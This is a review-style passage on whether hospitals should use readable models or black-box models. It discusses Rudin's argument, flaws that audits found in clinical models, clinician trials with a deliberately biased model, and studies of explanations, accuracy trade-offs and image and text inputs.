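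Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that any separate explanation of a black-box model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race was a factor in the simple model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only age, criminal history and other inputs correlated with race.

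Her argument suggests comparing how well the imitation and the network predict deaths. If the imitation does as well, the hospital can use it and discard the network. If it does worse, the network's advantage comes from the part that the imitation leaves out, which nobody has read.

### Flaws found in black boxes

Auditors have found strange rules in black-box models. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted death in intensive care, built on the MIMIC records without first selecting the inputs. A closer look showed that a priest's visit strongly predicted imminent death. The prediction might fail in a hospital where priests visited more or fewer patients.

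The audits of bladder cancer and stroke models, by Abbas and colleagues and by Liu and Yang, also show that a black box with named inputs can be checked and, in the bladder cancer case, partly repaired. But those auditors knew which kinds of flaw to look for.

Unknown flaws are harder to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models that relied on misleading signals they had planted. They tested methods that highlight influential inputs, look for human concepts inside the model, or list the training examples that mattered most. None worked well when the user did not already know about the signal, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Methods that highlight inputs also sometimes pointed to a signal the model did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022)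 is more optimistic and proposes a way to measure whether an explanation method can reveal an unknown signal.

### Should hospitals have to use readable models?

Rudin thinks hospitals and courts should avoid the problem by using readable models from the start. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version of the rule would require an organization introducing a black box to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task.

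She also argues for readable models on grounds of accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models led the team to correct the data and its assumptions, which improved accuracy much more than changing the algorithm did. She accepts that readable models can take more computing and expertise to build, but considers a flawed high-stakes decision worse.

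Opponents of such a requirement point out that doctors often rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure how lithium stabilizes mood. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. On this view, a hospital should choose the model that performs best in careful tests, because a less accurate model can miss patients who need treatment.

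These critics also draw a different lesson from the asthma case, which is that a forecast made under usual care should not be used to decide who loses that care. This mistake can affect patients without asthma too, and a readable model may even encourage it if doctors think its curves show causes.

This is a fair account of the error, and people could recognize the error without reading any model, as Iezzoni did with the severity index in 1995. But recognizing it doesn't show which patients are in most danger. Reading the 2015 model pointed to patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain.

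Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that hospitals can demand both careful testing and an explanation. They reject the comparison with drugs because medicine already expects more understanding from the users of some tools, such as X-ray machines, which only specialists may operate. They add that trials are slow and expensive, and that people can rule out an implausible model by reading it before it reaches patients.

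Modern drugs must pass trials in which some patients receive them and others do not, but the pneumonia network had been tested only on old records. Even a trial could miss harm to a small group, as the earlier calculation for the asthma edit showed. Testing is essential to learn whether a model helps patients on average, but reading the model can show which patients the trial should examine separately.

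Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also favoured rigorous validation, and objected mainly to explanations of single predictions. Their view, as Cinà and colleagues summarize it, is that explanations can help people understand a model in general, but that doctors cannot reliably judge whether an explanation makes sense for one patient. The reply is that this applies mostly to images, because a doctor who learns that a prediction depends on glucose and body mass index can compare that link with medical knowledge.

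The two sides disagree less about auditing than about whether a hospital may deploy a more accurate model that it can only examine indirectly. In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to find a model's flaws and biases, but warned against using them to reassure doctors, because people may trust a model more when it appears transparent. Both sides support reading the pneumonia model before use.

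### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect patients once a flawed model is in use. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They asked each clinician to judge how likely pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were as causes of acute respiratory failure in nine real patients, based on descriptions that included symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays.

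Two descriptions came without a model's prediction and set each clinician's baseline. Six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction.

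Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The changes from that baseline, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions caused roughly one extra error in every nine diagnoses. Heat maps reduced the loss in accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped moderately or done slight harm. The researchers had expected clinicians to notice the problem because the maps highlighted areas unrelated to the illness. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the result was surprising.

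The experiment is good evidence against relying on heat maps at the bedside, but weaker evidence against reading a GAM before deployment. With a heat map over thin bones, the clinician has to work out that the model is responding to old age, while a plot of age would show a jump at 80 directly. The researchers did not test such a plot, and a direct plot can fail too, as it did when the data scientists overlooked the spike at age 38.

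### Newer studies of explanations

Later studies have mostly found that explanations make people more willing to follow advice but not much better at rejecting bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised how often participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overruled incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

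*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found a larger trade-off among 46 physicians. Access to a language model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had first answered incorrectly adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation, compared with 34% when it did not. But those who had first answered correctly resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it had a citation, compared with 92% when it did not. Cited and uncited answers may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not fully explain these differences.

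This pattern would be especially dangerous when a model's flaw affects a small group. If a model is right about most pneumonia patients but wrong about those with asthma, persuasive explanations could improve doctors' average accuracy while making them more likely to send asthmatics home.

Some results are more favourable to post hoc explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists with heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than radiologists who saw only the model's output. Those with heat maps more often followed the model's correct predictions and overruled its incorrect ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes another clinician study that found a similar overall improvement. Hatherley and colleagues also argue that doctors rely on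 human experts whose explanations do not describe exactly how they reached their judgements.

The benefit of explanations seems to depend on the task and the user. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports an experiment in which a model's predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy in reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments on skin disease in which explanations made lay people defer more to the software, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its mistakes.

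A hospital also can't assume that doctors will discover a flaw from their patients' outcomes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, software falsely classified some patients as especially responsive to a treatment. Most physicians still believed the classification after seeing that these patients and the others recovered equally often, even when the treatment helped no one. It is therefore safer to look for dangerous rules before the software starts giving advice.

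### How much accuracy is at stake?

Hospitals often lose little accuracy by choosing a readable model when their records have named inputs. The GA2M and the EBM roughly matched black-box models in the earlier comparisons on pneumonia, hospital readmission, heart attacks and intensive care. Rudin says differences in accuracy are typically small when the data consist of well-chosen, meaningful findings.

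These results do not guarantee a close match on other tasks, where flexible models may have more to gain. The comparisons above also don't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by choosing an EBM over a tabular foundation model, a newer kind of model that developers train in advance on many tables of data and then apply to a new one. Rudin's weaker proposal would help here, because it would require the hospital to test both on its own task.

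A black box's better performance may not make up for a harmful rule that nobody has noticed. Suppose a hospital plans to treat 3,000 pneumonia patients at home, and old records suggest that three fewer of them would die if it used a black box instead of an EBM. The black box also contains an unnoticed rule that sends home patients who have a 5% risk of death there and a 1% risk in hospital. Sending home 75 such patients would cause three extra deaths on average, which would cancel the benefit. The old records would not show those deaths. Using the EBM would avoid them only if someone read its plots, recognized the rule and corrected it.

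### Images and free text

The choice is different if the inputs have no meaning on their own. A doctor knows what a rise in urea means, but not what it means for one pixel in an X-ray to become brighter. A GAM could have a separate curve for each of a million pixels, but if the patient stood slightly to the left, every curve would apply to a different piece of tissue. A doctor would therefore learn almost nothing from the plots, even though they would describe the model completely.

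Heat maps are a poor substitute because they show where a model found evidence but not how the model used it. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog produced nearly the same heat map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute." Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that heat maps were also consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on X-rays.

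Free text has a similar problem. The phrase "no history of asthma" contains the word "asthma", so a curve based on that word alone would treat patients with and without the condition alike. Keywords work better for short entries, such as the reasons for visits in the children's sepsis model, but they lose much of the information in a long medical note.

Developers can instead turn images and notes into named findings for a GAM to use. The pneumonia records already had yes-or-no entries for X-ray findings such as fluid around the lungs. If software makes those entries, however, a reader can see how the GAM uses them but not how the software produced them. Rudin describes a neural network that responded to the word "portable" on X-rays, which referred to the equipment rather than the illness. If similar software used that word to decide that a patient had fluid around the lungs, the GAM's plot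 for fluid could look medically sensible while partly reflecting which type of X-ray machine was used.
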